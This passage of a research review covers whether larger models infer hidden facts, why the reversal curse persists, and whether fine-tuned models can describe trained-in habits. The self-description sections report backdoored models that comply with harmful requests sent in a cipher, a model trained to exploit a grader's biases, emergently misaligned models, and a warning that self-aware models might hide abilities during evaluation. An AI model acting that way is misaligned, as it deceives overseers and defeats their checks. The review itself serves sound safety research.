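A small experiment in the same study avoids most of these problems. The team trained ten copies each of the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 models on the parity task, and both sizes beat the baseline. The smaller model was better at stating a variable's value when asked directly, while the larger one was better at using the value in a program, for example to decide which of two words to print.

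If size helped a model infer hidden information, the larger model should have been at least as good as the smaller one at stating it. Its advantage in using the value looks more like the pattern in the chatbot experiments, where small models could recall a description but were worse at acting on it. The programming prompts also included worked examples with other variables to show the expected format, and the larger model may just have been better at following them. This comparison covers one task and one pair of sizes, so it doesn't rule out a benefit from size on the other tasks.

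Comparing only two model sizes can also mislead about a trend. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters on predicting a function's output from examples in the prompt. The two larger models did clearly better than the smallest but did not differ significantly from each other. Testing only the smallest and largest might have suggested that performance improved steadily over the whole range. Because the examples were in the prompt, the result is only weak evidence about inference from training data, but the same thing could happen there.

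In a later attempt to reproduce the city and function tasks on an open model, success depended on how many layers were trained. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, fine-tuned the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 with rank-64 LoRA. The model showed almost no ability to infer the hidden city or function when they applied LoRA to every layer. Applying it to a single layer worked well for the function 3x + 2 across a range of early and middle layers, and had some success with the cities. The best layer was 2 for that function and 15 for Tokyo. They suggest that training one layer may work better because it avoids overfitting, where a model fits its training examples too closely to generalise from them. They also found that the successful fine-tuning mostly amounted to adding a fixed vector that pushes the model towards a concept it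 already has.

So a 12-billion-parameter model can look almost incapable of this kind of inference or fairly good at it, depending on which layers the researchers train. If the best choice of layers changes with model size, comparing sizes under one fixed set-up could produce a trend that has little to do with the models' abilities. The Gemma result also makes it harder to attribute GPT-3.5's difficulty with functions like 3x + 2 to the model being too small. However, GPT-3.5 had to write out a definition, whereas Wang and colleagues scored only whether the model's most likely next word fragment was correct, which is probably an easier test.

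*Out-of-Context Abduction* extends the idea to a task that combines stated facts with examples. The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on descriptions of three invented chatbots, including Pangolin, which answers in German, and Axolotl, which uses words that start with vowels. They then showed each model up to ten replies in one chatbot's style, presented as the model's own, and asked for its name. To answer, the model had to infer from the replies which of the learned descriptions fit.

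GPT-4o called itself Pangolin more often after seeing replies in German, but it failed with the other two chatbots. It became less likely to call itself Axolotl after seeing replies full of words that start with vowels. GPT-4o mini failed with all three chatbots. The difference between the models is consistent with larger models being better at this, but it is based on one chatbot and two models whose sizes OpenAI has not disclosed.

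The amount of evidence in the training data may also matter. Treutlein and colleagues used about 5,000 examples for each city, while Terry used only about 100 sports teams for each region and did not get the predicted political shift. The hidden rule in Terry's data was that all the teams came from one region. The models may have learned that rule without it showing in the results, because the test questions were all about politics and a preference for coastal teams doesn't logically imply liberal politics.

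## Why does the reversal curse persist as models grow?

In September 2023, Berglund and colleagues tested four GPT-3 models on reversing invented facts, such as one about the composer of "Abyssal Melodies". The models did not get better at this with size, although they did at acting as invented chatbots.

### The celebrity experiment

The team had GPT-4 invent 90 celebrities, each with a description meant to fit only that person. Every model trained on 30 facts with the name first, 30 with the description first, and 30 in both orders, with the two orders in separate documents. The team included facts in both orders so that a model could learn from them that such facts tend to appear both ways round. Each fact had 30 wordings for each order in which it appeared, making 3,600 short documents in total.

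The 175-billion-parameter model almost never produced the description when given the name, and it scored 0.0% at producing the name when given the description. Picking one of 30 names at random would have scored 3.3%.

A model could score zero and still have learned a weak link between description and name, if it always preferred some other name. To check for this, Berglund and colleagues gave the model the description from each name-first fact, in ten wordings, and compared the log probability of the right name with that of a random wrong one. They trained each of the four sizes three times. The table gives the average difference, calculated from their figures for each run. A positive number would mean that the right name was more likely.

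| GPT-3 parameters | Right name minus wrong name (log-probability) | Runs in which the right name was likelier |
|---|---|---|
| 350 million | −0.52 | 0 of 3 |
| 1.3 billion | −0.57 | 0 of 3 |
| 6.7 billion | −0.77 | 0 of 3 |
| 175 billion | −0.20 | 1 of 3 |

None of the 12 differences was statistically significant. There is no evidence of a link from description to name at any model size, and the negative signs may only reflect which wrong names happened to be used for comparison. The smaller gap at 175 billion parameters doesn't establish a trend, because the three runs at that size ranged from −0.70 to +0.28.

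The team tried to remove the curse by varying the training settings on the smallest GPT-3 and on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-1, and by enlarging the dataset to 40,000 documents, but neither helped. They also replaced the celebrities with instructions about how to answer particular questions. LLaMA-1 models with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters followed more than 80% of the instructions that put the question before the answer. When the answer came first, all three scored below 7%, which the team attributed to chance.

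Unlike the chatbot tasks, reversing a fact takes almost no skill beyond using the stored fact, so if larger models generalised more in every way, reversal should be one of the easiest places to see it. When Berglund and colleagues put the fact in the prompt, along with three worked examples, even the 350-million-parameter model reversed at least 96.7% of the facts. The models lacked only the ability to recall a trained fact in the reverse direction, and a model 500 times larger lacked it too.

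### Which reversals are valid?

"A is B" is loose shorthand, and reversing a sentence often makes it false or meaningless. "Uriah Hawthorne is a composer" doesn't imply that any given composer is Uriah Hawthorne. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) therefore define the task with a relation and its proper inverse, such as "parent of" and "child of". They note that where no valid inverse exists, a test may measure a model's tendency to reverse things it shouldn't.

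The celebrity descriptions avoid this problem because each is meant to pick out one person. Calling the result a failure of logic still goes a little too far, because training teaches a model to predict what people write, and a model could in principle work out a conclusion without being likely to write it. Berglund and colleagues make the more modest claim that, since people often state the same fact in both orders, a good learner that sees one order should somewhat raise the probability it gives the other. Their models did not raise that probability.

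### Updates in one direction

The most direct explanation comes from the way next-word training changes a model. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, worked it out for a transformer with a single layer. Under their assumptions, the model amounts to a table of scores, with a row for each name it has read and a column for each word that could come next. The probability of B after A is

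p(B | A) = exp(Y[A,B]) / Σ exp(Y[A,C])

where the sum runs over every word C in the vocabulary. Training on a sentence that leads from A to B makes these changes at each step, with learning rate η:

- Y[A,B] rises by η(1 − p(B | A))
- Y[A,C] falls by η p(C | A), for every other word C

Both changes are in row A. The reversed question starts from B, so its answer depends on row B, which training on this sentence doesn't change. Suppose the vocabulary has 1,000 words and every score starts at zero, so each word has a probability of 0.1%. With enough training, the probability of B after A approaches 100%, while the probability of A after B stays at 0.1%. Training on many other pairs in both orders doesn't help, because they change only their own rows.

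Zhu and colleagues then trained a 24-layer transformer from scratch on 140 pairs in both orders and 60 pairs in only one. The model learned its training sentences almost perfectly, but its predictions for the 60 missing reversals were never better than random guessing. The same analysis predicts that a model trained separately on A to B and B to C will not infer C from A directly, the failure Balesni and colleagues found with two-hop questions.

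This argument doesn't depend on the model being small. In a still simpler model, where each word is a fixed random vector, wider vectors allow a stricter limit on accidental reversal. Wider random vectors overlap less, so an update to one pair changes other pairs less. If real models behaved this way, extra width would make accidental reversal rarer, but the vectors in a trained model aren't random.

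Training reinforced the inference that City 50337 was Paris because it improved the models' predictions. When a dataset always puts a celebrity's name before the description, learning to go from the description to the name doesn't improve any prediction. A larger model may be better at finding patterns that reduce its training error, but learning this reversal wouldn't reduce that error.

### One person in two roles

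Transformers can learn to reverse facts under the right conditions, so the score table can't be the whole explanation. In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, Wang and Sun (2025) gave every entity and relation its own learnable vector in place of a written name. They trained standard transformers on many facts in both orders and on others in one order, then tested the missing reversals. The score for each test was one divided by the rank the model gave the correct answer, so first place scored 1 and second place 0.5. Average scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.98.

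More examples of reversal raised the score, but more layers made little difference. With 100,000 entities to learn the reversal rule from, a one-layer model scored 0.96 and an 18-layer model 0.98. With only 2,500 entities, both scored 0.82.

The curse returns when the model has to read and write names. Wang and Sun connect this to the binding problem, a question in cognitive science about how a brain or network joins scattered information into a single concept. When a model reads "Tom Smith's wife is", its lower layers combine the pieces of the name into a representation of Tom Smith. Its upper layers need a representation that produces his name when the answer is "Tom Smith". Ordinary training doesn't force the two representations to match, so a fact the model stores about Tom Smith as a subject may not be available when he is the answer. Shi's experiments on two-step questions suggested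 a similar split between being able to produce the word "Japan" and having a usable representation of the country.

Wang and Sun also suggest that names interfere with each other during training. If a and b are the model's representations of two people, one training step changes a by

Δa = −η‖α‖² gₐ − η(α·β) g_b

Here α and β are the patterns of neuron activity that the two names produce. The gradients gₐ and g_b give the direction of change that would increase the error for each person. The first term is the intended update. The second term adds part of the other person's update, and it grows with the overlap between the two patterns. Learning something about Tom Smith can therefore alter what the model stores about Tom Jones.

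Wang and Sun tested the idea by building a model that predicts the next concept instead of the next piece of a name. The model could reverse facts, but it did worse as they added layers and as more people shared a first or last name. They argue that the interference builds up from layer to layer. If they are right, adding layers, which is one of the usual ways to make a model larger, could make reversal harder. The names in the experiment were artificial pairs of symbols, so it is unclear how strong the effect would be with real names.

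### Models that fill in blanks

Masked diffusion models are a useful comparison because they can be the same size as ordinary language models but train differently. They learn by predicting randomly hidden words in a text from the words on both sides. To write, they start with blanks and fill them in over several steps.

When a sentence such as "Alice's child is Bob" sometimes appears with Alice hidden, the model has to predict Alice from Bob, which next-word training on the same sentence never requires. Jeon and colleagues point out that this is only part of an explanation, because the blank comes before Bob in the training sentence but after Bob in the reversed question, "Bob's parent is ...". The model has to apply what it learned with one word order to the other.

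In a one-layer model, Bob's contribution to the score for Alice is α × Y[Alice, Bob]. Y is the stored link between the words, which is the same wherever they appear, and α is the attention weight from the blank to Bob, which depends on position. Training with Alice hidden strengthens Y, so the model can use the same link to answer the reversed question as long as the blank still attends to Bob. Under certain statistical assumptions, the attention scores in the two arrangements provably tend to rise and fall together.

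Their small experiments fit this account. One-layer masked models answered 34% to 56% of reversed questions correctly after training in one order, while one-layer next-word models answered none correctly. When they switched to a position encoding that exactly preserves the match between the two attention scores, reverse accuracy rose above 99%.

They also fine-tuned five larger models on facts stated in only one order. The table gives the models' accuracy in the reverse order.

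| Model | How it trains | Trained from parent to child | Trained from child to parent | T-REx (general facts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B | Fills in blanks | 48.3% | 43.7% | 81.5% |
| Dream 7B | Fills in blanks | 50.0% | 54.0% | 35.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Next word | 15.9% | 6.9% | 2.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Next word | 0.5% | 1.4% | 2.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | Next word | 3.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |

At 7 or 8 billion parameters, the training method makes a far larger difference than size did across the whole GPT-3 range. Llama's 15.9% may partly reflect knowledge from pretraining, since the parent and child pairs come from Berglund and colleagues' list of real celebrities.

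A model may answer correctly in both directions without having stored a single fact that it can use either way. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared BERT-Large, an older blank-filling model with 340 million parameters, with the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Gemma still predicted the next word, but each training example showed the sentence first with some words hidden and then in full. On the celebrity facts, BERT reached 86.4% reverse accuracy. Gemma reached 45.0%, compared with near zero after ordinary next-word training.

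When the researchers never hid the name that the reversed question would ask for, accuracy fell to 0% in both models. Inside the models, a fact and its reversal were no more closely linked than two facts that shared only a person or a relation. In some comparisons, they were no more closely linked than two unrelated facts. This suggests that blank-filling makes a model store a separate record for each direction, although the tests could have missed a more complicated link.

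### Reversal in the prompt

A much larger and more capable model shows the same gap between facts given in the prompt and facts learned in training. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same celebrity facts both ways. With the whole training set in its prompt, the model almost always picked the right name from four options. After fine-tuning on those documents, it almost never did, scoring far below the 25% expected from guessing.

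The score was so low because the fine-tuned model always chose names that had appeared as answers in training, whatever the description. This bias could also explain why GPT-3 scored below chance, and it makes the log-probability test better evidence than accuracy alone.

The difference fits how the models work. When the sentence is in the prompt, a model reading the description can attend to where it appeared earlier and find the name next to it, so the model needs no stored link from description to name. After fine-tuning, the sentence is no longer in the prompt, and the model has only the links that training created.

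Fine-tuned models can reverse some facts when other facts help them infer the reversal. Lampinen and colleagues also built a set of facts about 110 categories of animals and objects, with invented words in place of the real ones. Gemini did better than chance on reversals within this set. If a model has learned that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings, the second fact can help it conclude that eagles are birds. The celebrity facts have no related facts that could help in this way. The animal and object set is probably more relevant to ordinary documents, which usually say several related things about the same subject.

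### What fixes it

Paraphrases don't fix the reversal curse, although GPT-3 needed them before it would act on the chatbot descriptions. The celebrity data already had 30 wordings of each fact, all in the same order. Adding reversed sentences to the training data works. In a controlled study, *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) found that training on both orders made forward and reverse accuracy nearly identical. Lampinen and colleagues automated the creation of such data by having a language model write rephrasings, reversals and other consequences of the training documents, which they added to the training set. Gemini's accuracy on the celebrity reversals rose to about the level it reached when the facts were in its prompt.

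Training on the extra documents lets the model reverse the facts they cover but doesn't teach it to reverse facts in general. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen, 2026) tested the method on Gemini 2.5 Flash with a second set of facts that had no extra documents. The method gave no measurable improvement over ordinary fine-tuning on those facts.

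Training the model to reason in writing before it answers worked better. The model did well on questions with an indirect route to the answer, even for facts outside the reasoning training. For pure reversals, it learned to suggest candidate names and check each one by recalling its description, which turns one backward question into several forward ones. It scored well above chance, but its checks were often wrong, so it did far worse than when the facts were in its prompt.

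One remedy adds near-tautologies to the training data, without any reversed sentences. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on 100 invented marriages. The data stated that Alice's husband is Bob, and also that the wife of Alice's husband is Alice and that the name of Bob is Bob. With these additions, accuracy on "The wife of Bob is" rose from around zero to about 50%.

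The method is sensitive to small changes. It failed when the researchers used the plainer sentence "The name of Alice is Alice", and the model tended to answer that Bob's wife is Bob. It worked almost perfectly when the names were single tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, but accuracy fell to 10% for names of three tokens. This fits Wang and Sun's view that the problem is in assembling names. The longer tautology also requires the model to produce "Alice" after a question about a wife, which may matter for the same reason that hiding the name did in Coda-Forno and colleagues' experiments.

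All of these remedies change the data, the training objective or the amount of written reasoning. A 1-billion-parameter model with the right extra sentences reversed about half of its facts, while GPT-3, at 175 billion parameters, reversed almost none. No model in these experiments was large enough for ordinary one-way fine-tuning to teach it the reversed facts.

### Facts from pretraining

Large models answer many reversed questions about the real world correctly. Pretraining data often contains a well-known fact in both orders, so a correct answer doesn't show that the model inferred one order from the other.

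Berglund and colleagues tested for the curse in such facts by asking GPT-4 about the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It could name a parent 79% of the time. For example, it could say that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer. This produced 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When they gave GPT-4 the parent and asked for the child, it succeeded 33% of the time, even with ten attempts at each question. They suspect that few documents start from the parent, but they couldn't check this without GPT-4's training data. GPT-4 may also have been trained to withhold information about private individuals. But the LLaMA-1 models, which had no such training, were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

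The gap is smaller in a broader test of more recent models. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To find out whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the preceding passage and checked whether it could supply the missing detail. They then asked about the stored facts in the article's order and in reverse. Twelve of the 13 models did worse in reverse. Without written reasoning, GPT-5 knew 82.9% of the stored facts in the original order and 74% in reverse. When it could reason first, the gap shrank from 9 points to 2.

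These figures don't show that the curse has faded since GPT-4. The questions are different, and the order in which Wikipedia states a fact is weak evidence of how often the fact appears the other way round elsewhere in the training data. When researchers control the order, recent models such as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3.5 still show the curse.

Calderon and colleagues also found that reversed questions were no harder than direct ones when the model could choose from a list of answers. They conclude that models store the association in both directions and only have trouble recalling it. It is at least as plausible that the model takes each answer on the list and checks the fact in the order it learned, much as Gemini did in its written reasoning. Doing so wouldn't require a link in the reverse direction.

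The Gemma 3 results bear more directly on size. From 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, the share of facts the models failed to store fell from 85% to 23%. The share they stored but could not reliably recall grew, reaching as much as 40% when they answered without written reasoning. A fact counted as recalled only if the model correctly answered questions about it in both orders and in different wordings, so these figures don't isolate reversal. Still, the larger Gemma models improved more at storing facts than at using them flexibly.

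## Can models describe the habits they were trained into, and do larger ones do it better?

The reversal experiments used facts about other people, but fine-tuning can also change how a model behaves, which gives it something to know about itself. In *Tell me about yourself*, the January 2025 study that introduced behavioural self-awareness, Betley, Bao and colleagues found that models can sometimes describe such habits. If these descriptions were reliable, developers could ask a fine-tuned model what it had learned instead of testing it to find out. But Bozoukov and colleagues warn that a model that understands its own behaviour might be better at hiding its abilities during an evaluation.

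Besides risky choices and insecure code, the study used a game called Make Me Say, in which the model steers a conversation until the user says a target word, such as "ring". The model must not say the word first or reveal what it is doing, and the user doesn't know there is a game.

In their version of the study, Bozoukov and colleagues asked the risk-taking model to choose between risk and safety and to rate its appetite for risk from 0 to 100. They asked the coding model whether the code it writes is secure, and the game-playing model which word it wants the user to say. The game-playing model had to pick the word from a list of ten, define it or name a film with it in the title.

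### How small a change is enough?

Bozoukov and colleagues compared a LoRA adapter on every layer with a rank-1 adapter in a single layer. They also tried steering vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers added to the model's internal state. They extracted one vector from the changes the rank-1 adapter makes and trained another directly. The table gives the share of responses that described the habit.

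| | Risky choices | Insecure code | "Ring" | "Spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Gemma 2, 9 billion | Qwen 2.5 Coder, 32 billion | Gemma 2, 27 billion | Gemma 2, 27 billion |
| Adapter on all layers | 100% | 82% | 72% | 68% |
| Rank-1 adapter, one layer | 100% | 85% | 66% | 56% |
| Vector extracted from the adapter | 100% | 76% | 64% | 53% |
| Vector trained directly | 100% | 87% | 66% | 61% |

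A tiny change is nearly enough, although the rank-1 scores come from whichever layer worked best. The change is specific to the habit. When the team trained the same 32-billion-parameter model on risk and on code, the two sets of vectors pointed in nearly unrelated directions, and vectors from one domain produced correct self-descriptions in the other at most 22% of the time.

The team suggests that models may take on separate "self-aware personas" instead of developing one general self-awareness. That may be right, but the vectors have to represent what each habit is, and "I take risks" differs from "my code is insecure". The vectors could therefore point in different directions even if the model uses one shared mechanism to describe both habits.

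These results provide little evidence about a size threshold. They show that 9 billion parameters are enough for the risk task, but the team tested nothing smaller and used only one size for each task. The smallest model has the highest score, probably because its task is the easiest. The study also doesn't report baseline scores from before fine-tuning.

### The same habit at five sizes

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, provide a much better comparison. They trained five Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, to choose between products on behalf of 100 fictitious characters, such as a Gregor Samsa who is buying a washing machine. Each character has five hidden weights, drawn at random, on features such as noise and price. The value of an option x to the character is

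U(x) = Σ pᵢ (xᵢ − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the weight on feature i, between −100 and 100, and the fraction rescales the feature to run from 0 to 1. Suppose Samsa's weights are −100 for noise and 40 for capacity, and two machines differ only in those features. The first, at 0.2 for noise and 0.5 for capacity, is worth −20 + 20 = 0. The second, at 0.6 for noise and 1 for capacity, is worth −60 + 40 = −20, so the model should choose the first.

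The training data contains only choices. In a separate conversation, the researchers tell the model to imagine being the character and ask how heavily it weighted each feature. They then correlate the reported weights with those they infer from the model's choices and call the result "faithfulness", where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

All five sizes learned to choose well, with a correlation of about 0.9 between the inferred and true weights. Before training, every model except the smallest gave reports that were somewhat faithful to its choices, and larger models' reports were more faithful, probably because common sense shaped both. Learning random weights disrupted that agreement, and only the 32-billion-parameter model began to recover it. At 4 and 8 billion parameters, faithfulness fell below zero, meaning that the reports tended to contradict the choices. The team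 can't explain this result.

With better training settings, the 32-billion-parameter model learned to report its habit accurately, but only long after it had learned the habit itself. At step 1,000, its choices already matched the true weights at 0.82, while faithfulness was about 0.25. By step 3,000, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83. The team found these settings by trying 15 configurations on this model, and didn't run the same search on the smaller Qwen models. But a search on Gemma 4 covered two sizes, and only the 31-billion model combined accurate choices with accurate reports, though some of its runs failed.

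This is the best evidence that larger models describe their habits better, but it doesn't establish a fixed threshold. The 14-billion-parameter model failed when the team trained all 40 of its layers, yet it reported far more accurately when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20. Training only later layers didn't help, so the smaller number of trainable parameters can't explain the improvement. The team guesses that a preference has to be stored early enough in the network for the model's existing mechanisms to put it into words. Larger models may just be more likely to store it there under ordinary training.

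The gap also narrowed when the team let the 32-billion-parameter model reason in writing before answering. Its reports were then fairly accurate even early in training, when its immediate answers were poor. The model apparently contained the information before it could state it without reasoning first.

### Practice at self-description

Models may also need training in how to describe their habits. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned hundreds of copies of a model, giving each a known habit, such as mentioning tidal pools in any context. They then trained a single LoRA adapter that makes any of these copies describe its habit, and tested it on copies with habits that were not used to train the adapter.

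Without the adapter, Qwen3 models with 0.6, 4 and 14 billion parameters described their habits less than 10% of the time, and larger models did no better. With it, the rate rose from 37.7% in the smallest model to 77.3% in the largest. Larger models were therefore better at learning to report their habits, though size made little difference without that training. The flat trend is consistent with the results of Atkinson and colleagues, whose models also failed at 14 billion parameters when every layer was trained.

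The adapter's successes call for some caution, because it often makes a model report habits the model doesn't have. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) tested such adapters on seven implanted behaviours. The adapters missed some of them entirely and consistently named wrong ones instead.

The hardest habits to describe are those that appear only in response to a hidden trigger, or backdoor. Shenoy and colleagues included 100 models with such triggers in the training set, such as one that introduces errors only when the user asks it to fix spelling. They then applied the adapter to nine versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 that refuse harmful requests in plain English but comply when the request is in a cipher. From the adapter's answers, a summarising program identified the willingness to comply in seven of the nine models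 at least once, but the answers never mentioned the cipher.

Shenoy and colleagues point out that the cipher's name appeared only in the users' messages, which the model was never trained to produce. The reversal curse may add to the difficulty, because the model was trained to go from the trigger to the behaviour, and answering a question about the trigger requires going the other way.

The adapter also had limited success with a model that had 52 habits, all of which served to exploit the biases of an automated grader. The model admitted to 16 of them with the adapter and 2 without it, but it never said that it was trying to please the grader. A model can apparently describe many of its habits without identifying their shared purpose.

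### Harmful models that rate themselves

A third comparison uses the emergent misalignment set-up. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, mini and nano, on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 pieces of insecure code. Each model then rated itself from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful) on scales such as good to evil.

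After the trivia training, the average self-ratings were nearly the same: 0.69 for the full model, 0.67 for mini and 0.65 for nano. They had risen by 0.68, 0.65 and 0.56 from before training. After the code training, the full model's rating rose by 0.50 and the others' by 0.26 each. The full model's larger rise doesn't necessarily mean it rated itself more accurately. Of the three models trained on code, mini behaved most harmfully but rated itself the least harmful. The team also used a much lower learning rate for nano, which makes it harder to attribute its results to size.

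Vaugrante and colleagues see self-awareness in the broader pattern. Across 15 models, including the originals and copies retrained on correct answers or secure code, self-ratings and measured harmfulness had a rank correlation of 0.79. The trivia result has a duller explanation, though. A model trained to answer questions wrongly may also answer wrongly when asked whether it is good or evil. Retraining on correct answers would then reverse the self-rating without any self-knowledge, which is what happened. The retrained trivia models rated themselves at 0.15 on average, although their measured harmfulness was still 0.43. (The harm score counts only the worst of ten replies, so the two scales aren't directly comparable.)

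### Knowing whether a fact will come to mind

*Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* (Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych, 2025) covers the widest range of model sizes, but it studies a different kind of self-knowledge. It tests whether a model's internal state shows in advance that the model is about to recall a fact correctly. The study used Pythia, a family of open models built for comparing sizes, and facts about footballers, films, cities and songs.

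For each fact, they gave the model a sentence that stopped just before the answer, such as one about who directed *Inception*. They labelled the fact "known" if most of the relevant word fragments in the answer were among the model's 500 most likely choices, and "forgotten" if most ranked in the bottom 30% of its vocabulary. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the model's internal activity, to predict the label before the model produced the answer.

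| Pythia parameters | Probe accuracy | Accuracy from always guessing the commoner label | Gain | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 82.2% | 82.2% | 0.0 points | 0.55 |
| 1.4 billion | 83.1% | 80.3% | 2.8 points | 0.84 |
| 6.9 billion | 82.7% | 74.6% | 8.1 points | 0.86 |
| 12 billion | 79.4% | 67.4% | 12.0 points | 0.85 |

The probe's gain over guessing grows with model size, as Tamoyan and colleagues report, because guessing gets less accurate while the probe's accuracy doesn't improve. Small models have forgotten most of the facts, so always predicting "forgotten" works well, but the labels are more balanced in larger models. The last column avoids this problem by showing the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen known fact a higher score than a randomly chosen forgotten one, where 0.5 is guessing. This rises sharply between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters and then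 stays flat. In Gemma 2, the 2- and 9-billion-parameter models were also about equal on this measure, at 0.90.

A threshold somewhere below 1.4 billion parameters therefore seems plausible for this signal, but that is only weak evidence about habits. A probe detects the signal, so the model doesn't have to describe anything. The signal may also be part of recall, since a fact the model is about to state probably leaves a stronger trace than one it isn't. A habit such as a taste for risk is a pattern across many possible prompts, so the model would have to summarise something that no single prompt shows it doing. These models also learned their facts in pretraining, so the study doesn't test what narrow fine-tuning adds.

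### Introspection or likelier words?

A simpler explanation for much of this self-description is that training on risky gambles may make everything connected with risk more likely, including the word. Asked "risk or safety?", the model would then output "risk" without using any information about how it behaves. A single steering vector that produces the right answer fits this explanation well, because the vector could just be pushing the model towards the concept of risk.

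Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, state the objection in general terms. To test whether a report depends on an internal state, researchers change the state and see whether the report changes. But fine-tuning could change the habit and the report separately, so the report could be accurate without depending on the habit. Betley, Bao and colleagues had left open whether the habit causes the report or the training data causes both.

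An accurate report can therefore be ungrounded. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey gives the example of a model that correctly calls itself a transformer because developers trained it to say so, not because it examined its own architecture. A small experiment in *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) shows how easily this can happen. After the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 learned to respond to questions with arbitrary words, it could also predict its first word. The study attributes this to the model associating each question with its trained answer.

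The difference matters most in unfamiliar situations, where a report that depends on the habit should change if the behaviour does, but a memorised "I take risks" could stay the same.

Atkinson and colleagues' results are harder to explain as training only making certain words more likely. Every question names all five features, so making "noise" more likely wouldn't lead the model to answer −50 for one character and 80 for another. The delay also counts against this explanation, because if learning a habit automatically made the matching description more likely, the description should have improved along with the choices, not thousands of examples later.

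The team also checked whether the same parts of the model drove both the choices and the reports. They trained small adapters, each for one new character, on the early 32-billion checkpoint, which reported badly, and the late one, which reported well. For each adapter, they estimated how much every part contributed to the choices and to the reports. The two sets of contributions had an average similarity of 0.34 for the late checkpoint and 0.08 for the early one, on a scale where 1 is identical. The early checkpoint also needed 8 to 12 times as many parts as the late one to reproduce a given share of an adapter's effect on one task using the parts that mattered most for the other.

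So when reports are accurate, the same learned weights tend to drive both the choice and the report. This is evidence against the choice and the report being two separate effects of the training data. However, the two groups' scores overlap, so the test can't show which explanation is right for an individual model. The test would also be less informative for the risk task, where a single push towards "risk" could lead a model both to gamble and to use the word.

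Another approach is to let a model's behaviour drift and check whether its descriptions change with it. In *Introspective Coupling* (2026), four models with 4 to 32 billion parameters learned to explain their answers from a fixed set of explanations. At every size, the trained models' explanations matched their own current behaviour better than they matched the original labels. Pure memorisation does not easily explain this result, although these models, unlike the risk-taking models, were trained directly to explain themselves.

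Morris and Plunkett thought the cleanest test was one of Lindsey's, which doesn't use fine-tuning. Lindsey added a vector for some concept to a model's internal state and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. A vector for "bread" is unrelated to the idea of injection, so it shouldn't directly cause the model to answer yes. A commenter replied that it might still do so indirectly: if the vector makes the model inclined to talk about bread, answering yes gives it a chance to do so.

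*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) partly answers this. Models still detected injections when the prompt invited them to discuss any concept if they noticed nothing, and when it penalised naming a concept. They didn't claim to detect an injection that hadn't happened in either case. A Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters detected injections more often than a Gemma 3 model with 27 billion, but the two also belong to different model families. Training makes a large difference at a fixed size. Before post-training, which turns a pretrained model into an assistant, the Gemma model couldn't distinguish injections from their absence. After post-training, suppressing its tendency to refuse requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%.

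Noticing a momentary disturbance is different from knowing one's habits, and ordinary assistants predict their own habits poorly. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked 12 models to predict their own behaviour on nine evaluations, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer in each school subject when a user pushed back. The average correlation between predicted and actual behaviour was 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test questions, but asking about "capable AI agents in general" gave 0.28. Other models' predictions about themselves matched a model's behaviour better still, at 0.35. The models seemed to be describing AI assistants in general, and understating harmful behaviour when asked about "you".

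The same control would help with the fine-tuning experiments. If a model trained on gambles also describes its user and other assistants as preferring risk, its answer about itself probably reflects a general tendency to produce the word "risk".

Blandfort and Pawar found no clear benefit from scale either. On the four evaluations where they could compare frontier models with smaller ones, the frontier models' self-reports were better by only 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.12 to 0.17. That interval is wide enough to include a modest improvement, and the frontier models differ from the smaller ones in much more than size. The habits tested also came from a model's whole training, and a habit newly trained in with thousands of uniform examples may be much easier to describe.

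## Does training on documents about an AI system change how the model itself behaves?

In the self-description experiments, researchers trained a habit into a model and asked the model to describe it. Other researchers have done the reverse, training a model on descriptions of a habit and checking whether it adopts the habit. This matters because pretraining data contains a lot of text about AI, including writing about films with murderous computers and papers on how language models cheat.

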